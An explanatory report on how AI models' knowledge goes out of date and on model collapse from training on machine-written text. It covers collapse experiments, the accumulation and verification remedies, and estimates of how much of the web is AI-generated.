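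If 5% of the facts a user needs change each year and nobody updates the model, about 77% of the facts it learned will still be correct after five years (0.95⁵), and about 60% after ten. If a long task depends on ten such facts, and they change independently, the chance that all ten are still correct after five years is only about 8% (0.95⁵⁰).

Facts don't all change at the same rate. Suppose instead that nine tenths of them never change and half of the rest change every year. The loss in the first year is still 5%, but about 90% of the facts are still true after five years. A model's knowledge could therefore go out of date quickly at first and then hardly at all. A mathematics tutor might remain useful for decades, while an assistant that answers questions about prices or software versions would need constant updates.

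In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela and colleagues trained several standard types of prediction model on data from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, left them unchanged and tested them on later data. Quality declined in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly. These models made narrow numerical predictions, so the 91% figure doesn't apply to language models.

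*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) tested language models on prediction questions that a program generated from each day's news. Accuracy fell as the events became more recent and the models' training data more out of date. The decline continued even when the researchers gave the models relevant news articles. Part of the decline may not reflect a loss of useful ability, because the models may have read about the outcomes of older events in training.

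### Other ways to learn what has changed

The simplest remedy is to let a model look things up. Most AI assistants can search the web, and PPC Land describes a Google service that gives them access to about 40 million pages of software documentation and refreshes its index every 24 hours. A good manual can replace many questions on Stack Overflow. Human programmers also rely on search. In the 2026 developer survey, 83% said they search online when they first tackle a technical problem, according to @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026).

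But a search finds only what somebody has published, and a growing share of that is machine-written. Stack Overflow discussions also recorded things that manuals leave out. Cornelißen cites a comment warning that a solution no longer works from version 3 onward. When a programmer discovers the same thing in a private conversation with an AI model, other programmers can't find it.

AI companies can often learn from their users' conversations. When a programmer pastes an error message into a chat, tries the suggested fix and reports back, the company learns whether the fix worked. AI assistants hold a vast number of these conversations, so the total amount of human data about programming may be growing while the public part shrinks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that this gives today's leading companies a lasting advantage, because their competitors can't train on the same conversations.

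Session data has gaps, though. Employers may forbid the use of confidential code, and a chat usually contains the model's answer and the user's reaction, but not the better answer an expert might have given. Stack Overflow is trying to make some of this knowledge public again with a test version of a site where AI agents share and check solutions.

Developers can train a model on facts that nobody had to write down, such as the measurements that weather stations, satellites and payment systems record automatically. A model can also run experiments. If its training data doesn't cover a new version of a software library, it can install the library, try a few commands and read the error messages. This works well for programming because each test takes seconds and costs almost nothing. But a drug trial takes years and needs patients, and no experiment on a computer can establish how a court will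 interpret a new law.

The most vulnerable knowledge is therefore the kind that volunteers used to write down for each other and that a machine can't easily test. Governments will keep publishing laws and companies will keep writing product manuals, because both have their own reasons to. A retired engineer who knows why a certain pump fails in cold weather has less reason to write it down if nobody asks in public.

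### Models in which people stop producing knowledge

Several papers from 2026 use mathematics to explore what could happen if people produced less and less knowledge as AI use spread. Their results follow from their assumptions, and none reports a real AI system losing capability this way.

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, describe a game in which pairs of people make something together. Model collapse here means a loss of quality or variety when developers train models repeatedly on the output of earlier ones. Each person can do the work, leave it to AI or do nothing. Human work adds b/2 to what each partner receives and costs the worker c_h. AI work costs less, c_a, and adds a/2, where

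a = b − m·x.

Here x is the share of people who use AI, and m sets how fast AI gets worse as more people use it. Over time, people copy whoever is doing better.

In one of the paper's examples, b = 4.5, c_h = 2, c_a = 1.5 and m = 2. Before AI exists, everyone works and receives 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. People who use AI give up only 1.5 instead of 2, and AI is at first just as good, so people switch to it until its falling quality cancels the saving. This happens when x = 2(c_h − c_a)/m, or half the population, has switched, and everyone then receives 2.25. Those who still do their own work give up 2 as before, but some of their partners now contribute less. AI users do no better than this group, because otherwise more people would switch. Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare when a task would get done without AI and the population settles into a mix of AI users and people who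 do their own work. For tasks that nobody would otherwise do, AI raises welfare in the model.

The game's weak point is its assumption that AI must get worse as more people use it, which ignores the option of rolling back to an earlier model. The assumption makes more sense if m represents the ageing of a fixed model in a world that produces too little new material to update it. The game also limits the decline, since people return to their own work when AI becomes bad enough. Stack Overflow offers some support for this. After ChatGPT's release, questions on subjects with little existing data made up a larger share of the total, which suggests that people still turn to each other where AI is weak.

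In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) model how human thinking ability, data quality and model capability affect one another. In their equations, thinking ability declines as people hand more of their thinking to AI, which leads to worse data and then to weaker models. They identify three possible outcomes: all three quantities grow, all three settle at a steady level, or thinking ability and data quality decline while the models get stuck at a low level of variety. The outcome depends on the share of thinking that people hand over, and they claim that decline begins once this share passes a critical value.

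The equations they simulate don't produce such a sharp threshold. For any fixed u above zero, the equations have one stable resting point, which falls smoothly as u rises. Like Baumann's game, the model leaves out rollback. Wu and colleagues describe it as a conceptual framework that nobody has validated quantitatively, so it can illustrate how such a loop might work but can't predict when one would occur.

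*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) examines the loss of human skill rather than the supply of training data. In its model, people hand over more work as AI improves, and they forget skills they don't practice. In simulations, skill collapses when AI reaches about 85% of expert performance. According to the paper's own table, GPT-4 passed that level in March 2023. The model fits mathematics scores from 15 countries from 2003 to 2022 well, but it uses internet adoption as a stand-in for handing work to machines, so the fit doesn't test AI's effects.

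If Park and colleagues are right about skill, the brake in Baumann's game could fail, because people who had forgotten how to do the work could not return to it when AI got worse. They cite some direct evidence of such losses from an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than others on an exam taken without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such loss.

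## The model collapse experiments

If people write less in public while models write more, developers will train new models partly on text that older models produced. Over several generations, this can cause model collapse, in which the models' output loses quality or variety. Several teams have produced model collapse in experiments, and it is the basis of the best-known argument that new AI models could become worse than their predecessors. Researchers disagree about whether it could also affect frontier models.

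The most cited study, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), describes an early and a late stage of collapse. Early on, models lose the rare cases in the original data (the tails). Later, their output bears little resemblance to that data and usually varies much less.

### How errors build up

Suppose a model is trained on human text and generates a new dataset, and a second model is trained only on that dataset. Shumailov and colleagues identify three kinds of error that can arise. The first is sampling error, which occurs because a finite dataset leaves some things out by chance. The second occurs because the model may be too simple to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two separate humps. The third comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best weights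 even with unlimited data. The second model learns the first model's errors as if they were accurate data and adds its own.

Shumailov and colleagues consider sampling error the most important. To see its effect, imagine a model that only reproduces items as often as it saw them. If an item appears once among M items and the model generates M new ones, the chance that it leaves this item out is

(1 − 1/M)^M ≈ 37%,

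and this is nearly the same for a thousand items as for a trillion. Once an item is missing from a dataset, no later generation can recover it. Rare surnames die out in an isolated village for the same reason. Repeating the calculation gives these chances of loss:

| Copies in the original data | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
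| 100 | almost never | almost never |

If the process continues long enough, a single item fills the whole dataset. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Position* that the number of generations this takes is proportional to the dataset's size multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. With a quadrillion tokens of text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed the onset of total collapse. This calculation is a good reply to predictions of total collapse, but rare items disappear far sooner, as the table shows.

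Language models also do more than copy. A model that has learned arithmetic can solve a sum that never appeared in its training data, but it can't work out a missing fact such as the name of a village's last blacksmith. The copying calculation therefore describes the loss of isolated facts better than the loss of general skills.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest numerical case starts with a bell curve. Each new curve is fitted to 100 samples drawn from the previous one. Maximum likelihood, a standard fitting method, gives the curve that makes the samples most probable. That curve's center is the average of the samples, and its variance is their average squared distance from that center.

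This variance is slightly too small on average, because the samples lie closer to their own average than to the true center. With M samples, the expected variance after n generations is

σ²·(1 − 1/M)ⁿ,

where σ² is the original variance. With 100 samples it shrinks by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations about 37% is left (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The tails shrink much more than the variance. In the original curve, about one sample in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the center. In a curve with 37% of the variance and the same center, only about one in 1.4 million lies that far out. The center also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over 100 generations.

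The 37% figure is an average raised by a few unusually wide curves. In a typical run, only about 13% of the variance remains. Shumailov and colleagues use a corrected formula that removes the bias, so the expected variance stays the same, but they prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. This can happen because the changes multiply. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the starting value, so equal percentage rises and falls gradually narrow the curve.

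Larger samples slow the process down. With 10,000 samples instead of 100, the expected variance falls by only about 1% over 100 generations. In the supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the team calculates the expected squared distance between the original curve and the latest one as approximately

(3/2)·σ²·(1/M₀ + 1/M₁ + … + 1/Mₙ),

where Mᵢ is the sample size in generation i. If every sample has the same size, this sum grows without limit. It stays finite only if the samples grow faster than in proportion to the number of generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that they must grow faster still when the fitting method is biased.

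### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the same idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They started with a pre-trained model and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next generation on these continuations, which formed a new dataset of the same size.

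The researchers measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text that it had not trained on. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. OPT-125m began at 115, and training on the real articles lowered its perplexity to 34.

When the team kept none of the original text, the later generations' perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, which would put it at about 54 to 62. These models were clearly worse than the one trained on real articles but much better than the model before any training on Wikipedia. In another set of runs, each new generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and the team reports only minor degradation. The team ran each setting five times. The paper plots the scores for generations 1 to 9 but doesn't list them. According to Schaeffer and colleagues,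 the plots in the 2023 preprint show perplexity rising, then falling to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the starting level.

Later generations produced more phrases to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, and also some text that it would never have produced. After a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a plausible if muddled passage about architecture, while the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The team suspected that repetition was causing the decline, but penalizing repetition doubled the perplexity.

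The team generated text with beam search, which keeps several of the most likely continuations at each step and so favors common wording over rare wording. This probably made the loss of variety worse. They also used a small model, and they trained it further instead of pre-training from scratch because that took less computing power. The experiment shows that a language model can deteriorate when it learns from its predecessor's output, but it can't show how fast a frontier model would deteriorate.

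Image models can deteriorate too. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Alemohammad and colleagues compared replacing real images with synthetic ones, adding synthetic images to a fixed set of real ones, and supplying new real images in every generation. In one test, they trained a face generator on a fixed set of photographs plus a growing number of synthetic faces. Its error, measured by comparing generated faces with real ones, doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. They concluded that a fixed set of real images only delays the decline, but the plateau could equally mean that it had stopped.

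### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing real data

In most of these experiments, the researchers discarded all or most of the real data after the first generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that new text on the web adds to the old text rather than replacing it. They compared the two cases by training small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. After each generation, the latest model generated a new dataset of the same size. The team trained the next model either on this dataset alone or on this dataset combined with all the earlier data.

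These are the losses on the original kind of story, where lower is better:

| Model | First generation | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

When synthetic stories replaced the old ones, the GPT-2 model's loss reached 2.91 by the tenth generation. It reached 9.85 when the models were made to write more predictably. Adding the synthetic stories to the old ones instead improved every model.

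The improvement doesn't mean that the synthetic stories were as useful as real ones. The later models had four times as much text and therefore took more training steps. A side experiment with a fifth of the stories allows a rough comparison. One pass through this smaller set gave a loss of 2.56, and adding three synthetic sets lowered it to 2.28. Three passes through the original stories alone lowered it to 1.99. Repeating the original text helped more than adding imitations, which fits Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that repeating text a few times is nearly as good as adding new text.

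GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in language suitable for a kindergarten. Such uniform text contains few rare cases that a model could lose, so the experiment is a weak test of early collapse. The team's test on photographs of faces is more informative. With accumulation, the error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces kept major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

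Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the difference mathematically for linear regression, which predicts a number y from d input numbers with a weighted sum. Each generation estimates the weights from T examples per round and then produces new values of y for the same inputs, with fresh random noise of variance σ². When each dataset replaces the last, the error after n generations is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

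When the datasets accumulate, the error is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The noise from generation i makes up only a fraction 1/i of the data at that point, and squaring the error turns this into 1/i². However long the sum becomes, it stays below π²/6, or about 1.645. The team also considered a case in which each dataset replaces the last but is larger than it, growing at the same rate as the accumulated data. The following table gives the error as a multiple of the first generation's error:

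| Generation | Replaced, same size | Replaced, growing size | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

A larger dataset therefore helps, but the error still grows without limit unless the original data is kept. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend the result beyond this kind of regression. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, if the model meets certain standard statistical conditions. They also construct artificial cases that violate these conditions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly despite accumulation.

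Even with accumulation, the tenth regression model has 55% more error than the first. The first model is always the best in the series, because the later ones receive more noise but no new information about the world. Accumulation limits the decline in this example but does not prevent it, and a developer would do better to keep using the original model.

### "Strong model collapse"

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked whether more data continues to help when some of it is synthetic. They too used linear regression, but they assumed that a fixed share p of the examples follows a slightly wrong rule. The number c² measures how far this rule is from the true one. With n examples and d inputs, the error is approximately

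σ²d/n + p²c²,

provided that n is much larger than d. More data shrinks the first term toward zero and leaves the second unchanged. Progress therefore stops at an error of p²c² unless the synthetic share itself goes to zero. This holds even if only 1% of the data is synthetic, which is the claim that made the paper well known.

However, the floor is only p² times the error that would remain after training on unlimited synthetic data alone. That is one ten-thousandth of that error with 1% synthetic data, a hundredth with 10%, and a quarter with 50%. A developer whose data included only a small synthetic share would notice the floor only after removing nearly all the other sources of error.

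The result also depends on c² staying the same. Better models may produce data with smaller errors, which would lower the floor. Developers may also be able to filter out the worst material. If they can tell real data from synthetic data, they can discard the synthetic part, which is the best policy in this regression when real data is plentiful. Dohmatob and colleagues also tested a scheme that repeatedly mixes new synthetic data with real data. It restored the normal rate of improvement but still did worse than training on the real data alone.

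The team also trained versions of GPT-2 on mixtures of simple stories and synthetic imitations of them. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the models' improvement, and the team expects it to plateau eventually. When trained on synthetic text alone, larger models did better than smaller ones at first but worse beyond about 30 billion tokens. This contradicts the usual expectation that a larger model is the safer choice, although the largest model tested had only 204 million weights.

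The two teams' results are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that error can stay bounded over the generations, and Dohmatob and colleagues show that it can stay above zero even as the dataset grows. In this report's terms, "strong model collapse" is a plateau. It would become a decline between generations only if a developer raised the share of synthetic data, or lowered its quality, enough to outweigh all other improvements.

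### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers can look at the same result and disagree about whether a model has collapsed. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, which are not equally relevant to whether AI could get worse:

| What authors call collapse | Is it a decline between generations? |
|---|---|
| Error rises sharply | Yes |
| Error is higher than with real data alone | Not necessarily, since the model may still beat its predecessor |
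| Error grows without limit | Yes |
| Variety shrinks toward zero | Yes |
| More data helps less than before | No, this means slower progress or a plateau |
| Whole categories of data disappear or blend together | Yes, for those categories |
| Rare cases disappear | Yes, for those cases |
| The model invents things unlike any real data | Yes, if it does so more often than before |

Whether the face generator described above collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. Its error doubled and then leveled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error was higher than with real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped growing.

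Definitions can also shift within a paper. Shumailov and colleagues define collapse as the loss of rare cases followed by a drastic change in the distribution, but they also prove that the distance from the original bell curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the curve's center drifting, not from its tails vanishing. A reader could easily mistake the theorem for proof that losing rare cases makes the error infinite.

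Schaeffer has argued for some time that the danger is exaggerated. In *Comments on Shumailov et al*, he reports rerunning the bell curve simulation with accumulated data and finding no collapse. In similar simulations in the supplement to the Nature paper, Shumailov and colleagues found that accumulation weakened the changes but did not eliminate them. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so *Position* is partly a defense of his own research. Even so, he and his co-authors expect models to lose some rare cases and say that nobody knows how many or how fast. By December 2025 researchers had still not agreed on a general definition of model collapse, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025).

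### Checking synthetic data before using it

In the experiments so far, each generation learned from the previous one's unfiltered output. Developers can instead have a verifier check each item and keep only what passes. The verifier might be a person, a better model or a program that runs code. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) examines this method, and its subtitle refers to "near-term improvements and long-term convergence".

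A verifier can turn decline into improvement by filtering a model's answers. Suppose 60% of the answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. About 87% of the accepted answers are then right. If the next model learns to answer that well, a second round of filtering raises the share to about 97%. The verifier can be far from perfect, as long as it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

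Filtering can't remove errors that the verifier doesn't recognize. If 60% of the original answers are right and 5% contain a mistake that the verifier accepts just as readily, that ratio will persist and accuracy will level off at about 92%. Filtering can also speed up the loss of rare cases. If the verifier accepts unusual right answers half as often as ordinary ones, ten rounds will reduce their ratio to ordinary ones by a factor of about 1,000.

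The model gains information from outside itself in this process. A program that runs code supplies such information because the code either runs correctly or it doesn't, whereas a model that judges its own essays supplies much less. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) gives a related result for simple statistical models, in which a suitable filter prevents collapse with less dataset growth than would otherwise be necessary.

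### Can one real data point prevent collapse?

A paper published in Physical Review Letters in May 2026 claims that a single outside data point can be enough to prevent collapse. Its preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), presents the argument for exponential families, a large class of simple statistical models that includes bell curves and coin tosses.

When such a model learns only from its own samples by maximum likelihood, certain averages that describe the data have the same expected value in the next generation as in the current one. Nothing pulls these averages back toward their true values, so they drift at random until the model permanently produces the same kind of data. Even one outside data point in each generation can pull them back, no matter how many synthetic points surround it. Regularization, which pulls a model's parameters toward preset values,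 can have the same effect in some models, but the outcome then reflects those preset values more than the original data.

One real data point is enough to prevent collapse in this sense, but the model's accuracy depends on the amount of real data. Suppose the model estimates how often a fair coin lands heads, and each generation learns from a large number of simulated tosses plus one real toss. According to the formula Jangjoo and colleagues derive, the estimate never gets permanently stuck at 0% or 100%, but in the long run it is equally likely to be anywhere between them. With 10 real tosses per generation, the estimate usually stays between about 28% and 72%, and with 100 it usually stays between about 43% and 57%.

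A language model would need much more than one real document. A single coin toss gives information about the only thing the coin model has to learn, but a real sentence about volcanoes doesn't help a language model retain a rare fact about tax law. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and work under very different conditions. Their proof also assumes that each generation finds the best fit, so it doesn't account for the limits of training. In Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, Roudi says the next step is to test the principle on larger and more complex models. According to the same article, no deployed AI system is known to have suffered model collapse.

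### When a new generation would be worse

Collapse could make a new frontier model worse than the last only if synthetic data displaced real data or greatly reduced its influence, and the developer had no reliable way to filter out the errors. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) find in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that, in their statistical model, training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse, while the result of training on a mixture depends on the amounts of real and synthetic data. Developers might also draw a training set of fixed size from a growing pool of real and synthetic text, so that the share of real text shrinks each time. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error seems to stabilize in this case too, but that nobody had proved this by early 2025.

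For capability to decline, the damage from synthetic data would also have to outweigh all other improvements. In most of these experiments, each generation has the same size and uses the same training method, so any loss from synthetic data makes the new model worse. Companies usually give a successor more computing power and better methods, so it could improve overall even if synthetic data did some harm. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of large-scale training on synthetic text does not necessarily make a model worse.

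If a model did collapse, its developer could recover by going back to an earlier version, just as the researchers could have returned to the first model in each of the experiments. The developer could also train again on the earlier data. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies already hold large collections of human text from before machine-written text became common. Shumailov and colleagues describe this as a "first mover advantage", because companies that start later may find it harder to obtain such text. General collapse is therefore unlikely to cause a lasting loss of AGI unless these collections also disappear.

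The loss of rare cases is harder to reverse because developers may not notice it. Suppose rare cases make up 1% of a test, and a new model's accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%, while its accuracy on everything else rises from 90% to 91%. Its overall score still rises, from 89.9% to about 90.5%. A developer who looks only at the overall score will replace the old model with one that fails on most cases involving rare diseases, small languages or unusual legal disputes. To prevent this, the developer has to test rare cases separately, using real examples set aside in advance.

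Rollback also can't supply clean text about recent events, because there may be no large collection of writing about them from before machine-written text became common. Recent information that few people have written down is therefore the most exposed to collapse.

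## Machine-written text on the web and in training data

In the experiments that produced the worst collapse, each model learned only from its predecessor's unfiltered output. A developer who collects text from the web, however, gets older human writing as well as machine-written text from many models, and can filter it. The risk of collapse in new models therefore depends on how much of the web is machine-written and how such text affects a model when it is only part of the training data.

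### How much of the web is machine-written

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) tracked the share of web pages written with AI for the Pew Research Center. They used Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that saves a snapshot of the public web about once a month and that many developers use for training data. They drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 pages in all. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a freely available AI detector that scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). They counted every page that scored at least 0.2, so the count includes pages that people wrote and AI substantially edited.

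In July 2026, 10% of the pages reached this threshold. Many of the others are older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, but only 10% to 15% of pages contain such a date, and they may not be typical of new pages. The 10% and 35% shares are consistent if a little over a quarter of all the pages are newer than ChatGPT.

AI writing has spread mainly on commercial sites:

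| Period | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| First half of 2024 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 2026, to July | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The last .gov figure comes from about five flagged pages out of 669, so the apparent fall since 2024 may be chance.

The detector flags some human text as AI-written and misses some AI text. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably written by humans. If it still wrongly flags 1% of human pages and misses no AI text, the true share of AI-written pages in July 2026 was about 9%. If it also misses a fifth of AI text, the true share was about 11%.

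Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 of the pages through a commercial detector from the same company, Pangram. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but because most pages are human-written, they would have agreed on about 90% by chance. The published figures imply that both detectors flagged about 3.5% of pages, and that another 4% were flagged by only one. So the overall trend is much more reliable than the classification of any single page.

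### Why estimates differ

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates from monthly samples of the Internet Archive that, by mid-2025, 35% of newly published websites contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text. Pew's figure for dated pages is also 35%, but it covers pages published over nearly four years, including the first months after ChatGPT's release, when there was little AI text. If the share has kept rising, it should be above 35% for pages published in 2026.

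The match is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because both teams used Pangram detectors, which may make the same errors. Dolezal and colleagues judged each site by its longest paragraph and excluded sites with no paragraph of at least 100 words. The marketing firm Graphite counted only article-style pages and estimated that around half were AI-generated, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*.

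Estimates of the machine-written share are higher for new pages than for the whole web because old pages remain online. A developer who trains on everything available gets a share closer to Pew's 10%, but one who needs text about recent events has to use newer pages, where the share is several times higher.

### Has the web become less varied or less accurate?

Dolezal and colleagues tested six feared effects of AI text by checking whether each became stronger in months with a higher AI share:

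| Feared effect | Measure | Correlation with AI share | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become more alike | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| Writing becomes more cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | Yes |
| Factual errors increase | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | No |
| Styles become uniform | Overlap in short letter sequences | 0.24 | No |
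| Pages link less to outside sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
| Text becomes padded | How well a computer can compress it | −0.02 | No |

The four negative results don't rule out harm. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the test could miss a moderate effect. The accuracy test was especially small. Fifty people checked claims from five articles each, for a total of at most 250 articles, or seven or eight a month.

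The positive results are also uncertain, because anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with the AI share too. A direct comparison of pages gives them some support. Sites with AI text were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites, although both groups scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. If AI text narrows the range of ideas on the web, some of the tails could disappear from the training data before a new model trains on it.

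### Synthetic text that developers choose

Developers deliberately put large amounts of machine-written text into their training data. They often use rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing document, for example as clearer prose or as questions and answers.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest published examples of training on machine-written text. The company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion weights. About 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text, and most of the rest was multilingual text and computer code. If all of this went into the 20-trillion-token mix from which the developers drew their training data, the mix was about 40% synthetic. The developers credit their whole data recipe for the model's performance, so the report doesn't isolate the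 effect of the synthetic data.

Feiyang Kang and colleagues measured that effect in controlled tests for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion weights on different mixtures of natural and synthetic text, using up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text came from Common Crawl. A model with 7 billion weights produced the synthetic text in three forms: web pages rephrased as clear prose, web pages rephrased as questions and answers, and textbook chapters written without a source document.

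With enough data, training on a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on natural text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than on natural text, and training on textbook chapters alone was clearly worse. The best share of rephrased text was about 30%, although the finer search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

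Larger models did not reliably produce better training text. Text rephrased by a model with 8 billion weights gave better results than text rephrased by one with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion weights did no better, and its clear prose was less useful.

Kang and colleagues also estimated the lowest loss each mixture would allow with unlimited data and model size. This estimate was lower for every mixture with synthetic text than for natural text alone. That contradicts a simple reading of "strong model collapse", in which any fixed share of synthetic text increases the final error. Rephrased text may do better than that theory predicts because its content comes from a human source.

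These encouraging results have several limits. The natural text had not been filtered for quality, so some of the benefit may have come from cleaning up bad pages, which a developer can do without rewriting them. Larger models tolerated a high synthetic share less well, and even the largest one tested was far smaller than frontier models. The tests also covered only one generation, so they can't show whether small losses would build up over many.

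The company PleIAs went further and trained small models on synthetic text alone. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how larger models turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some other material into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and exercises. A model with 600 million weights trained on this text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two models of the same size that PleIAs trained, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs.

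*It's All Training* also reports that the PleIAs models did much worse than competitors on some tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, because they had learned from a narrow set of sources. The team found that asking one large model for questions produced a narrow range of wording, even when the instructions changed, so it randomly varied the type of question, the difficulty, the imagined user and the language.

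### Unnoticed contamination

A developer who commissions rephrased text knows which documents it came from, which model wrote it and how much there is, and can remove it if test results get worse. The developer has none of this information about machine-written text that enters the data unnoticed. For example, the owner of an advertising site might ask a chatbot for fifty articles on boiler repair, give it no sources and publish the answers unchecked.

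The results for rephrased text are therefore weak evidence about contamination. The textbook chapters are a closer comparison because, like contaminating text, they had no source document to keep them accurate. A large share of such text does not automatically make a model worse. Models with one billion weights did better when trained on a mixture of one third textbook chapters and two thirds web text than on web text alone, once the dataset exceeded about 20 billion tokens.

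In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) trained models further on contaminated text and found no loss of accuracy that they could attribute to the contamination. However, their test was small and covered only English.

In the formula from the work on strong model collapse, the lasting error grows with the square of the synthetic share of the training data, so it would be about 12 times as large at 35% as at 10%. Contamination should therefore affect a model's knowledge of recent events more than its general abilities.

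### When many models learn from one another

Most collapse experiments follow a single model and its descendants, but text on the web comes from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network. Each point is a model or a data source, and an arrow from A to B means B trains on A's output. In their setup, human text is a stable source because it does not change. A model that nobody retrains is also stable, even if it contains errors.

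They say that a model collapses if its error, divided by the error of a model trained on the same amount of real data, grows without limit. For linear regression, and for a broader class of statistical methods with very large samples, they prove that the arrows determine which models collapse. A model collapses if no stable source reaches it, directly or through other models, and so does every model that learns from it. All other models avoid collapse, including some that train only on synthetic text.

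In one example, three models learn only from one another, and a fourth learns from human text and from one of the three. The fourth collapses no matter how small its share of synthetic text is, as long as that share stays above some fixed minimum.

This can take a very long time. The squared error of the isolated group grows roughly in proportion to the number of training rounds, t. A model that takes a share p of its data from the group picks up a squared error of about

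p²·c·t,

where c is the error the group adds per round. This grows without limit for any p above zero, but if p is 1%, the model needs 10,000 rounds to pick up as much error as the group adds in one.

Frontier developers all use human text, so their models are not an isolated group. Under this theory, they would not collapse merely by learning from one another. A more realistic danger is a cheap chatbot whose owner retrains it only on chatbot output and uses it to fill thousands of websites. The theory also leaves out filtering and rollback, which would let other developers stop learning from such a chatbot.

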